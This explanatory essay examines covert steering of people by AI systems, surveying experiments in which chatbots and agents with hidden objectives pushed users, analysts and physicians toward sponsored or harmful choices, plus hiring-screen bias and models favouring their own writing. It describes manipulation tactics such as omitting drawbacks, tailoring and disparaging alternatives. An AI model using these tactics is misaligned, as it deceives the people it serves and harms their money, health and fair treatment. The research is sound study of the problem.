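# Covert steering of people's lives by AI systems, and who answers for it

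## What covert steering means

AI systems rank job applicants, score borrowers, set prices and advise people on money and work. Suppose an applicant sends her CV to thirty employers in a year, and they all use the same ranking software. Each time, the software places her a little lower than her record warrants. At a firm that interviews the top eight, for example, it ranks her ninth instead of sixth. She gets fewer interviews, settles after some months for a worse-paid job, and has that job on her CV the next time she applies. No single ranking looks odd, and nobody tells her that the software marked her down.

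Covert steering is an undisclosed intervention by an AI system that pushes a person's later circumstances in a particular direction. In the applicant's case, the intervention is the change to her rank, which is downward at every employer. Software that misranked her at random, up as often as down, would make mistakes but would not steer her. The intervention is undisclosed because nobody who runs the system has told her about it. The effect on her later circumstances is the worse-paid job, not the low rank itself. The definition applies whether a human chose the direction or the system acquired it in training. It also applies to people who have not used the system, as the applicant never did.

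Such a push can work in two ways. One is influence through advice, where the system changes what a person chooses. Most writing on AI manipulation is about this kind. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for instance, defines manipulation as an AI system covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from that user. It cites experiments by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with such hidden objectives could lead people into harmful financial and emotional decisions. The other is a change of circumstances, where the system changes what a person can get, pay, see or do, and her own choice plays no part. The software ranked the applicant without changing her beliefs or wishes, so a definition based on changes to the user's mind doesn't cover her case.

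The direction can come from three sources. A deployer, the organisation that uses a model on its customers, applicants or staff, may order it. A developer, the company that builds and trains the model, may have designed it in without telling anyone. Or the system may have learned it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a recommender that maximises engagement by drawing users into a long video series, which they keep watching because of the time they have already put into it. A learned direction can also change people's circumstances. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which followed a workshop of thirty experts in March 2026, describes a hypothetical financial agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools) that treats rich and poor users differently because its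 optimisation criteria favour profit or lower liability.

| Source of the direction | Influence through advice | Change of circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer's orders | A firm gives its chatbot a hidden objective, and the chatbot talks customers into poor financial decisions (modelled on the experiments cited in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*) | An employer instructs its ranking software to mark down applicants with career gaps (hypothetical) |
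| The developer's undisclosed design | A developer trains a model to favour its business partners' products when people ask what to buy (hypothetical) | A developer builds a penalty for frequent house moves into a tenant-scoring model, unknown to the landlords who license it (hypothetical) |
| Behaviour the system learned or adopted | A recommender trained on engagement draws viewers into a long video series (Carroll and colleagues; hypothetical) | A financial agent built for efficiency treats poorer customers differently from wealthy ones (Jenkins and colleagues; hypothetical) |

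### Neighbouring kinds of influence

Open persuasion differs from covert steering because the influence is disclosed. Carroll and colleagues say that a person who knows about the influence and meaningfully assents to it is persuaded, while one who knows but does not assent is coerced. Manipulation requires that the person not know. Persuasion in this sense can be quite irrational. Graphic pictures of the damage from smoking may give a smoker no new information, but it is far from obvious that they manipulate him. Coercion leaves a person with one acceptable choice and relies on her seeing this and choosing accordingly. Changing her circumstances may also remove options, but this works just as well if she never learns that they existed.

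Nudging overlaps with covert steering but is not the same thing. A nudge, as the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term in 2008, is a way of presenting a choice that predictably changes behaviour, forbids nothing, leaves economic incentives largely unchanged and is easy to avoid. The usual example is the default on an organ-donor form, which many people keep out of inertia. A nudge counts as covert steering if an AI system adjusts defaults person by person without anyone saying so, but not if a form states its default in large type at the top. Much covert steering would not qualify as nudging. A higher interest rate changes a borrower's incentives, and a job seeker cannot easily avoid the consequences of a vacancy that a job site never shows her.

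Ordinary personalisation is harder to separate from covert steering, since a recommender without influence would be useless. Carroll and colleagues mention tutoring software that learns in which order to set maths exercises. The software is meant to change what pupils believe, and a pupil can sensibly ask for that. The useful test seems to be whether the direction of the influence is part of the service the person knows she is getting. A shop that orders its goods by what a customer tends to buy is personalising. It is steering if it learns which customers never compare prices, moves the high-margin goods up for them and still labels the list "recommended for you".

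Unintended bias is the hardest case to distinguish from covert steering, because it also pushes outcomes in a particular direction. A ranker trained on past hiring decisions may mark women down at every firm that uses it, though nobody wanted this and it does not further the system's objective. One way to separate the two uses Kenton and colleagues' definition of agents, reported by Carroll and colleagues, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. If a lender's model gives poorer customers worse terms because this raises the profit it was trained to maximise, and would stop if the profit went away, that counts as steering. It is bias if the skew is left over from old data and would persist whether or not it raised profit. Jenkins and colleagues' financial agent is a borderline case, as they blame both its optimisation criteria and the social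 hierarchies recorded in its training data. The customer may be unable to tell bias from steering, and bias that a deployer discovers and quietly keeps has arguably become the deployer's own steering.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

The most careful attempt to take AI manipulation apart is that of Carroll and colleagues, who find four criteria in the earlier literature.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises the reward it receives in training. A causal influence diagram can represent this formally as a graph with nodes for the system's decisions, for facts about the world and for the quantity that training maximises. The system has an incentive to control a fact X when a path runs from one of its decisions through X to that quantity. The posts a recommender shows today, for example, affect the user's tastes tomorrow, and those tastes affect tomorrow's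 clicks. If training maximises total clicks over time, a path runs through the user's tastes, so the recommender has an incentive to change them. If only the next click counts, that path disappears, although clickbait may still raise the reward. X could also be something other than a state of mind, such as a borrower's interest rate. A system with too little data or training may never act on an incentive it has.

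Intent is meant to identify the systems that reliably act on their incentives. Carroll and colleagues ascribe intent to a system if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They add that this doesn't imply that the system has a mind or excuse its designers. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Following Richens and colleagues, they count an action as harmful if she would have been better off on balance without it.

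Of the items on this list, covert steering requires only covertness, defined here as non-disclosure instead of unawareness. Awareness is hard to measure because people may be wrong about how a system works, asking them may prompt them to say yes, and even designers do not fully understand what their models do. Carroll and colleagues also leave open whether the ignorance that counts is of the decision procedure, of the training, or of the fact that a system is operating at all. Non-disclosure is easier to establish because it depends on what the developer or deployer told people, which is usually on record. They must disclose that the system steers people and in which direction, and a line in the terms of service about "automated tools" discloses neither.

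Steering need not cause harm. If the software had quietly moved the applicant up, it would have steered her too. Whether that would wrong anyone is a separate question, on which philosophical accounts of manipulation differ. But a definition that leaves out harm still faces the main difficulty in defining harm, which is choosing a point of comparison. To call the worse-paid job an effect of the ranking, one has to say what would have happened without the ranking, and people's lives change anyway. Carroll and colleagues face the same problem with recommenders, where the comparison could be a random feed, a competitor's feed or no platform at all.

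Incentives are useful evidence when an AI system has learned to steer people in a particular direction, because they suggest where to look, but they add little when a deployer ordered the steering.

That leaves intent, which is disputed. Some accounts of manipulation between humans require it, others require only an aim and recklessness about the means, and Kenton and colleagues define manipulation by language systems without it. Intent is disputed partly because it is hard to measure. Ashton, whose definition Carroll and colleagues discuss, says that a system intends a result if it has alternative actions, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from the result. An auditor of the ranking software could probably establish that other rankings were possible. Whether the software foresaw the applicant's worse-paid job depends on its internal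 model of the world, which nobody can simply read off in a language model (a system trained on text that produces answers, judgements or code).

Dropping intent also has a drawback. A system that is still exploring may try a covert and harmful action once, by accident, and a definition without intent would count this as manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), an analysis of the draft law, keeps intent to distinguish chance from a systematic pattern, and ties it to the word "purposefully" in the ban on manipulative techniques. Requiring a direction makes much the same distinction more simply. Thirty low rankings that serve the same end have a direction that one stray low ranking lacks, whatever went on inside the software.

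### Two experiments from before language models

Well before chatbots existed, companies were intervening on their users without telling them. Two cases from the 2010s are unusually well documented because the people who ran the interventions published the results.

Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, tested whether moods spread between people who never meet. For one week in January 2012, they altered Facebook's News Feed, the page where people see their friends' posts, for 689,003 users. One group saw fewer posts with positive words, and another saw fewer with negative words. Each time a user viewed the feed, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user's ID, though it stayed visible on the friend's own page. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

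The effects were tiny. People who saw fewer positive posts used about ten fewer positive words and four more negative words per ten thousand they wrote. People who saw fewer negative posts used about seven fewer negative words and six more positive words per ten thousand. Kramer and colleagues put the largest of these effects at 0.02 on Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two groups' averages by the spread among individuals. At that size the groups overlap almost entirely. The researchers argued that scale makes up for this, since even an effect of 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013. Their arithmetic is fair, but the experiment only counted words in status updates over a single week, which is an indirect measure of mood and doesn't show how anyone's life went afterwards.

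Users had accepted Facebook's Data Use Policy, and the paper treated this as informed consent. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on research with human subjects, but was concerned that the study might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out.

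The dating site OkCupid showed members numbers it knew to be false. It computes a "match percentage" for any two members from their answers to survey questions. Its co-founder recounts in *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (Rudder, 2014) that the site told pairs with a true match of 30% that their match was 90%, then told well-matched pairs that they were badly matched. In the fullest version, described in *Does Homogamy Matter* (Wade, 2014), the site showed pairs with true matches of 30%, 60% and 90% one of those three figures at random, so the figure was wrong two-thirds of the time.

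OkCupid counted an exchange of four messages as a conversation. When pairs with a 30% match saw their true score, the chance that someone sent a first message was 14.2%, according to an American Mathematical Society blog, and the chance that a first message grew into a conversation was about 10%. Quartz's *OkCupid experimented on users and proved everyone just looks at the pictures* puts the chance of a conversation at about 20% for well-matched pairs. Live Science's *Like Facebook, OKCupid Experimented with Users* reports that badly matched pairs who saw a false score of 90% did almost as well as genuine 90% matches. The false score therefore seems to have raised the chance of a conversation from about 10% to almost 20%, a far bigger effect than Facebook's.

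It rests on far fewer people. In WNYC Studios' podcast episode *#32*, Rudder spoke of "five-hundred or so people who sent messages". If that figure covers all nine combinations of true and displayed match, each had around 55 senders, and chance alone could easily shift a 10% rate by four points. Four messages is also a low threshold, well short of a date.

In the same interview, Rudder defended the false scores as ordinary product testing. He argued that whenever a site reweights its formula, it has to test the new version against the old, so some users will see different numbers for the same pair. He had not considered asking users to opt in, because people behave differently when they know someone is studying them. His comparison holds when both versions are meant to give the right number, but it is weaker when the site shows 90% to a pair it has calculated at 30%. OkCupid evidently saw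 some difference between the two, since it sent users the correct percentages afterwards.

The false low scores worked by both routes. A member who saw 30% beside a well-suited profile and moved on was choosing based on bad information. The profile's owner received one fewer message without making any choice, and she had nothing to notice until the correction came.

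## How AI advice changes a person's choices

OkCupid changed one number beside a profile, but an AI adviser writes most of what a person reads before deciding, so bias can enter in many more places. Suppose a man asks his bank's chatbot where to keep £8,000 that he will need in two years. The bank earns a commission on a bond fund that charges a fee for early withdrawal. It has instructed the chatbot to favour that fund in the system prompt, which is text that the company puts before every conversation and that customers normally never see.

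### How the bias gets into the answer

Steering can start with the choice of which options to list. Someone who asks an AI system about savings products will see three or four of the dozens available, and will probably pick one of those. If the account with the best rate is missing, they can't tell from the answer. SoylentNews reports a test in which researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington told 23 language models to favour a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 over another at $500 to $699. Eighteen of the models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. One model, Qwen 3 Next, withheld prices 24% of the time when the comparison did not favour the sponsor.

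View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* reasonably objects that the models were following instructions and that the researchers treated the cheapest flight as the best one, even though a more expensive one can be worth the money on a one-stop trip from New York to Mumbai. No travellers took part in the study, so we also don't know which flights they would have booked.

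The wording of the list matters as well. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) instructed chatbots to promote randomly selected "sponsored" e-books, then compared the chatbots' descriptions of sponsored and other books in the same conversation. On average, descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer. The chatbots used superlatives or emotional language for almost every sponsored book and hardly any other, a gap of 96 percentage points. They were also 65 percentage points more likely to tailor the description of a sponsored book to the reader.

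Much of the effect may have come from how the chatbots described the unsponsored books. They attached caveats or lukewarm phrases to these books 55 percentage points more often, and gave them perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often. Conversations with more of these two tactics were the most likely to end with the reader choosing a sponsored book, ahead of those with more tailoring. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a correlation. The models chose their tactics during each conversation, and may have used more of them with readers who were easy to persuade. Lavish praise showed no such link, but it was so common that there were few conversations without it for comparison.

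In the bank's case, the chatbot might warn that the savings account's rate can change at any time but leave out the bond fund's exit fee. Everything it writes is true, but the omission misleads the man. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners expect a cooperative speaker to give as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires. The man reads about one product's drawback and so assumes the other has none worth mentioning. The chatbot hardly needs to make false claims. These were rare in the e-book experiment, where outright fabrication was only 3 points more common for sponsored books. Checking the facts in such a transcript would therefore reveal few problems.

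Unlike a brochure, a chatbot can use a person's follow-up questions to steer him. If the man asks whether he can take his money out early, it can reply that he can do so whenever he likes and go back to the fund's returns. His question also shows that access matters to him, so later answers can stress how quickly withdrawals arrive. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) built advisers that did this systematically. The advisers received the user's personality profile and reasoned about the user's beliefs, wishes and emotions before replying. One version also had a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature. In financial conversations, it diverted attention in 23% of its replies and offered justifications in 16%, while urgency and made-up information each appeared in less than 4%. It tried to make people feel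 good in 46% of its replies about emotional problems, compared with 30% in financial conversations.

### How far choices move

Sabour and colleagues tested whether such an adviser can move people to an option that is worse for them. Each of the 233 participants worked through three imaginary decisions, either about money (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication, an online clothes shop) or about emotions (low self-esteem, a fight with a close friend, criticism at work). Every decision had one option that best suited the person in the story and three worse ones. For the fitness tracker, the worse options were a product modelled on pre-order scams, one that was over budget, and a cheap one whose subscription cost more in the long run. Participants rated the options out of ten, talked to an adviser for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

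All the advisers ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A neutral adviser worked for the user's benefit. A misaligned adviser had a hidden scoring rule that gave it 100 points for persuading the user to choose a particular bad option, 50 for any other bad option and none for the best one. The adviser with the list of tactics had the same rule.

*PNAS* published the final version of the study in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the misaligned advisers multiplied the odds of preferring the worse option by roughly five to eight. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and they make an effect look larger than percentages do. A rise from 30% to 68% multiplies the odds by five but the chance by little more than two. The shift was up to 38 percentage points in the financial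 decisions and up to 20 in the emotional ones. The list of tactics did not reliably increase the shift, so the hidden goal was enough to produce it.

With the neutral adviser, 28% of users' decisions in the financial scenarios still moved to a worse option according to the results section of the 2025 preprint, or 36% according to its abstract. Sabour and colleagues suspect biases in the model, though they had also designed some of the bad options to look attractive. But 32% of decisions made with the neutral adviser moved to the best option, compared with about 5% of those made with the misaligned advisers. Part of the harm from the misaligned advisers was therefore that people missed good advice they would otherwise have had.

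These were ratings of imaginary products, and a bad choice had no consequences for the participants. Salvi and colleagues came closer to a real purchase by asking 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose one of 5,495 Kindle titles, which they expected to receive. Some used an ordinary search page and others a chatbot running on one of five recent models. Whenever the chatbot searched the catalogue, it got back the five closest matches, one of them sponsored at random. A reader unaffected by the promotion would therefore have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

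The table below also gives a detection score, which is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who had noticed no bias scored zero. The last column concerns a later offer to swap the book for a dollar, which participants answered once before and once after the researchers told them about the sponsorship.

| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book, once told |
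|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot with orders to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot with orders to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

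Moving from a search page to a chatbot did not significantly change the share of sponsored choices. Instructing the chatbot to persuade did, and the five models differed little in how persuasive they were. Labels lowered the share by 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers had planned the sample to detect differences of about ten points, so they may have missed a smaller effect. They also recruited the labelled and hidden groups in February 2026, some weeks after the other three, so comparisons between the two rounds are reliable only if the samples were alike.

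Chatbots were less persuasive when instructed to conceal their aim. They did less tailoring and wrote fuller descriptions of the unsponsored books, and their success rate fell from 61% to 41%, still nearly twice the rate for the search page. A company that hides the persuasion apparently has to accept less influence, at least with the models of early 2026.

It is less clear that the experiment left anyone worse off. The sponsored book was picked at random from the five closest matches in a catalogue drawn from readers' lists of the decade's best books, so it was probably about as suitable as the other matches. Between 30% and 39% of participants kept their book when offered a dollar instead, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots produced real conviction, but if the books were equally good, readers would have kept them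 at similar rates anyway. The experiment is strong evidence that a chatbot can steer a choice, and weaker evidence about what people think of the result.

Advertising can also appear in conversations that have nothing to do with shopping. In Inside Retail, the computer scientists Brian Jay Tang and Kang G Shin describe an experiment in which 179 people did everyday online tasks with one of three chatbots. One was ordinary, one included undisclosed advertisements and one included labelled advertisements. A participant who asked for a diet and exercise plan might get a recommendation for a particular calorie-tracking app. The advertisements made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse at many tasks, yet many users preferred its answers and found them friendlier and more helpful. Some said they had "outsourced" their decisions to it. These are the participants' own impressions, and only about sixty people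 used each chatbot if the researchers divided the participants evenly.

### Whether expertise protects people

Shoppers may give way easily because little depends on which book they choose and they have no special knowledge to draw on. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, published by the AI developer Anthropic in October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested people with relevant training. They gave 50 specialists in causal inference (working out from data what causes what) an evaluation to carry out with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A fictional farming cooperative ran an advice programme for its members, and the specialists had to recommend whether to expand or end it. Along the way they made four choices of method, each between two defensible options, such as measuring productivity by yield per hectare or by yield per unit of cost.

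A coin flip decided which side the agent would favour on each of these choices and on the final recommendation, and the analysts did not know this. The agent had to make an honest case. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, it was also not allowed to distort the data and had to change its position if the evidence contradicted it.

The analysts followed the agent's advice in 86% of the method choices, where 50% would have meant no influence. On balance, the coin determined about 72 of every 100 choices. Mediafax reports that analysts who had stated a view before the agent gave its own switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed. The 6% is a rough estimate of how often they would have switched anyway. It is probably a little low, since the agent's agreement will have encouraged some of them to keep their view.

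The agent's push had less effect on the final recommendation. About 54% of the analysts backed expansion when the agent did, compared with 36% when it favoured the other side. The main estimate of this effect was 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.069, and on the lenient one-sided test, according to TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*). Yet the coin flips for the method choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. Herdagdelen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, but the result makes sense because the methods shaped the numbers, and the analysts based their recommendations largely on the numbers. An analyst who was wary of the agent arguing for a conclusion could therefore still have had her recommendation decided by the coin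 flips, through her earlier choices of method.

The 86% may not show how far experts defer in general. The researchers deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*. Both options were reasonable, so an analyst who heard a good argument for only one was not wrong to choose it. The analysts also knew statistics but not farming, and Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, suggests that experienced farmers might have been harder to sway.

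Deferring to the agent may have been sensible. Six of eleven other analysts who chose to work without one made serious errors of method, compared with three of the fifty who used it. The eleven had less experience on average, so the comparison isn't fair. Still, people who find that an agent usually improves their work have good reason to stop arguing with it over every point, which makes it easier for a hidden preference in the agent to influence their decisions.

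*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the same month, tested steering between options that expert consensus had classed as correct or harmful, rather than between two defensible ones. In the study, 225 neurocritical care physicians from 42 countries made diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases from their field. Each physician used the same model in two conditions, one in which the researchers had instructed it to steer towards correct options and one in which they had instructed it to steer towards harmful ones. Across 2,485 decision points, the rate of harmful decisions was 2% with the helpful instructions and 49% with the harmful ones, while the rate of correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected.

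This is the most worrying of these results because the physicians had the knowledge to recognise the bad options and the authority to reject them. No patient was at risk, and doctors might be more careful with real patients, where colleagues, nurses and the patient's condition could also alert them to a mistake. But the gap was 47 points, large enough that the effect could persist even if doctors were much more careful.

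### Whether people notice

Most people in these experiments did not notice the steering. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the adversarial model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and only two of the 225 physicians suspected systematic steering. Barrit and colleagues conclude that physicians' expertise and final say are not enough to make conversational AI safe in clinics.

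Most participants in the shopping experiment missed the steering because they never became suspicious. With the chatbot that openly pushed its books, 22% reported some bias, and those who did were right about 80% of the time when they named the promoted books. The detection score of 18% is the product of these two figures. With the concealing chatbot, only 15% reported any bias.

Sabour and colleagues did not ask participants about hidden motives, so their figures count only people who mentioned them unprompted. In the financial scenarios, 13% of people mentioned them with the plain misaligned adviser, 29% with the misaligned adviser that had a list of tactics, and none with the neutral one. The tactics thus drew more suspicion without reliably making the adviser more effective. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than one in ten people voiced suspicion of the misaligned advisers.

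User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence of good advice. In the financial scenarios, 87% of participants called the plain misaligned adviser helpful and 79% said the same of the misaligned one that used tactics, against 97.5% for the neutral adviser. In the emotional scenarios, the plain misaligned adviser scored 86.5% and the neutral one 87.2%. Nonalgorithmic, a site written by Azra Bihorac, asks what hospitals can learn from surveys of clinicians' satisfaction with an AI model. Judging by these figures, they would learn little about whose interests the advice serves.

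One reason is that a person normally sees only the answer she got. The man with £8,000 never reads what an unbiased chatbot would have told him. People had the same difficulty in an Anthropic experiment from December 2025, even though the AI had no hidden motive. AI agents traded second-hand goods on behalf of 69 employees, some of whom got a weaker model in parts of the experiment. Sellers with the stronger model received $2.68 more per item on average, but the people with weaker agents did not realise they were losing out, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*.

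Asking people afterwards why they chose as they did does not help much either. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked their analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Six guessed that the study was about AI influence, as Wright reports, but none suspected a coin flip. The analysts need not have been dishonest or deceiving themselves, since someone who accepts a good argument can reasonably give it as her reason. But her account then does not explain why she heard that argument and not the equally good one for the other side.

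Warning people in advance has worked poorly so far. Even with a warning and labels, the e-book readers scored only 35% on detection. Tang and Shin report that half of the participants who received labelled advertisements did not notice any advertising language. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty and fracking while a biased program suggested how to continue. Their opinions moved in the direction of the program's bias, and neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards prevented it. A warning that some advice is biased may be too general to act on, because it doesn't specify which sentences to discount or by how much.

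Software that warns users during a conversation could be more specific, but it would have to know which conversations are changing people's views. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) examined how well language models can detect this. They had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain discuss everyday questions with a chatbot that had a hidden harmful aim, a hidden benign aim, or no hidden aim. Before and after, participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100. For example, someone who asked whether to start investing rated the claim that investing more is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

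Existing methods for spotting manipulative language did not predict how far beliefs moved. When Shen and colleagues asked language models to predict the change directly, the predictions correlated with the real changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, which means they accounted for about 9% to 25% of the variation. Some of the rest is surely noise, since people don't place a slider at the same point twice. But the result also suggests that a blatant attempt at manipulation may leave one person unmoved while a mild one persuades another.

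### From a single choice to a lasting outcome

None of these experiments followed anyone long enough to see how their choices turned out. A 38-point shift in ratings would change how someone's life goes only if several other things were also true.

People may well act differently than they did in the experiment when more is at stake. Few people spend an evening comparing e-books, but many spend one comparing mortgages. The physicians are some evidence that higher stakes don't make people harder to mislead, since they were working on serious cases, though not with live patients. TecnoAndroid describes further evidence from five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, with 3,132 participants. Participants answered hard questions after seeing AI suggestions that were deliberately wrong. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while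 their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones weakened the effect only slightly. But such payments are small compared with a mortgage, and an experimenter can't make them large enough to show how people would act when that much is at stake.

Other sources of advice could also change the person's choice. Most of the experiments gave people little chance to check what the AI told them, and Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look the books up on the web. Outside the laboratory, the man with £8,000 may talk to his sister, read a newspaper's table of savings rates or ask a second chatbot. Any of these could turn up the account that the bank's chatbot left out. How much this would reduce the effect is unknown. It probably varies a lot, because people seek second opinions about money more readily than about a quarrel with a friend.

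It is also unclear whether this influence lasts. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research by Costello and colleagues in which AI advice changed people's beliefs, and the change lasted after the advice ended. In the e-book experiment, roughly a third of participants kept their book at first. When the researchers revealed the sponsorship, that share fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion, so about one in seven of those who had wanted the book gave it up. The rest kept to a choice that a random draw had helped to make, though they had only a few minutes to reflect on it. Salvi and colleagues consider it possible that, over months of use, people might come to trust an adviser more, or might catch it misleading them and stop listening.

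Many choices continue to affect a person after the influence behind them fades. In Sabour and colleagues' fitness-tracker scenario, the most worrying option is the subscription, because a buyer who falls for it once pays every month until she cancels. The man in the bond fund may see through the chatbot's advice within a week and still have to pay to get out, but someone steered to a book they dislike can stop reading it. Inferring lasting outcomes from experiments is therefore easiest to defend for contracts, medical treatments and other choices that are hard to reverse. These are also the choices that researchers cannot ethically steer people into for real.

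In all of these experiments, researchers instructed the advisers to steer people. The experiments therefore measure what happens when an adviser has a hidden objective, but not how often advisers in everyday use have one.

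## How AI systems change a person's circumstances directly

A biased AI adviser has no effect on someone who ignores it, but hiring software, credit models and pricing systems determine which jobs, loans and prices a person can choose from, whether or not she agrees. Suppose that one of the thirty applications sent by the job applicant discussed earlier was for an accounting job at a large firm.

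### From the advertisement to the score

A woman looking for work is unlikely to apply for a job if she never sees the vacancy. An employer that advertises on a social network usually sets an audience and a budget and lets the platform choose who sees the advertisement. The platform's software estimates how likely each member is to click and what other advertisers would pay for the same space on her screen. If cosmetics firms bid heavily for women of her age, a job advertisement with a fixed budget may go mostly to men, even though the employer never asked for that. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) cites earlier research by Datta and colleagues and by Lambrecht and Tucker on hiring algorithms that put particular groups at a disadvantage. Each woman either sees the advertisement or doesn't, and one who doesn't see it has no rejection to question.

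Once she uploads her CV, parsing software sorts the text into fields such as employer, job title and dates. An error here can hurt her chances more than a low score later. If the firm requires five years' experience and she has six, but the software misses the dates of one three-year job, she appears to have only three and fails the requirement. Some sites show applicants the extracted fields and let them correct mistakes, while others only confirm that the application has arrived.

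The software then scores the applicant. One method turns the CV and the job description into long lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. Another gives both texts to a language model, along with the employer's instructions, and asks for a score or a yes-or-no answer. The applicant sees neither the score nor the instructions, and small changes to the instructions can affect the result a good deal.

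In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether AI models discriminate when screening job candidates. They took 111 real CVs from information technology, varied the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked several models whether to offer an interview. The prompt always warned against discrimination, and when it contained little else, the gap between groups was close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The racial gap in interview rates for Mistral Small, a model that anyone can download, went from 2 to 11 percentage points. With text from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gap vanished when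 the models had to explain their reasoning first, but came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, even after Karvonen and Marks deleted every phrase about diversity from Meta's text. Earlier research had found the opposite. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) describes a simulation in which Black men did especially badly. According to the University of Washington, the three models tested favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11%. Those models ranked CVs by similarity, whereas Karvonen and Marks asked chat models for a decision. That may explain the difference, since developers train chat models to avoid open discrimination. An employer's choice of product may therefore determine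 which groups are favoured, without the employer knowing it.

Bias of this size isn't inevitable. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) applies the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. All the language models fell short for combinations of race and gender, but a scoring model built for hiring stayed at about 91% or above. This is a single comparison that needs independent replication.

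The models' written reasons would not reveal the bias to the applicant. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations that accompanied biased decisions and found no mention of race or gender. They also found none in the explanations for 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed.

Karvonen and Marks removed most of the gap in the open models by editing the models' internal calculations. As a model reads a CV, it represents the text at each stage as a vector, v. They found a direction, u, along which the vectors for Black and white candidates differ on average, and a second one for gender. They then replaced v with v − (v·u − b)u, where b is the midpoint between the two groups, so that every candidate had the same value along that direction. The remaining gap was always below 2.5 points. They intended this as a fix, and it seems to be a good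 one. But whoever runs the model chooses b, and a different value would presumably push decisions towards one group while the prompt stayed the same, though Karvonen and Marks did not test this.

An applicant who writes her own CV can also be at a disadvantage because of its style. Xu and colleagues took 2,245 CVs written by people before language models were in wide use, and had models write a new opening summary for each one from the rest of the CV. The same models then chose the better of the two summaries, which described the same career. After adjustment for measures of writing quality, the larger models showed a self-preference of 67% to 82%. This is the difference between how often a model picks its own summary and how often it picks the human one, so at 82% it picks its own about 91 times in 100. When five human summaries and five of the model's own competed for four interviews, the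 model's were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. Accounting and sales were among the fields where human-written summaries fared worst.

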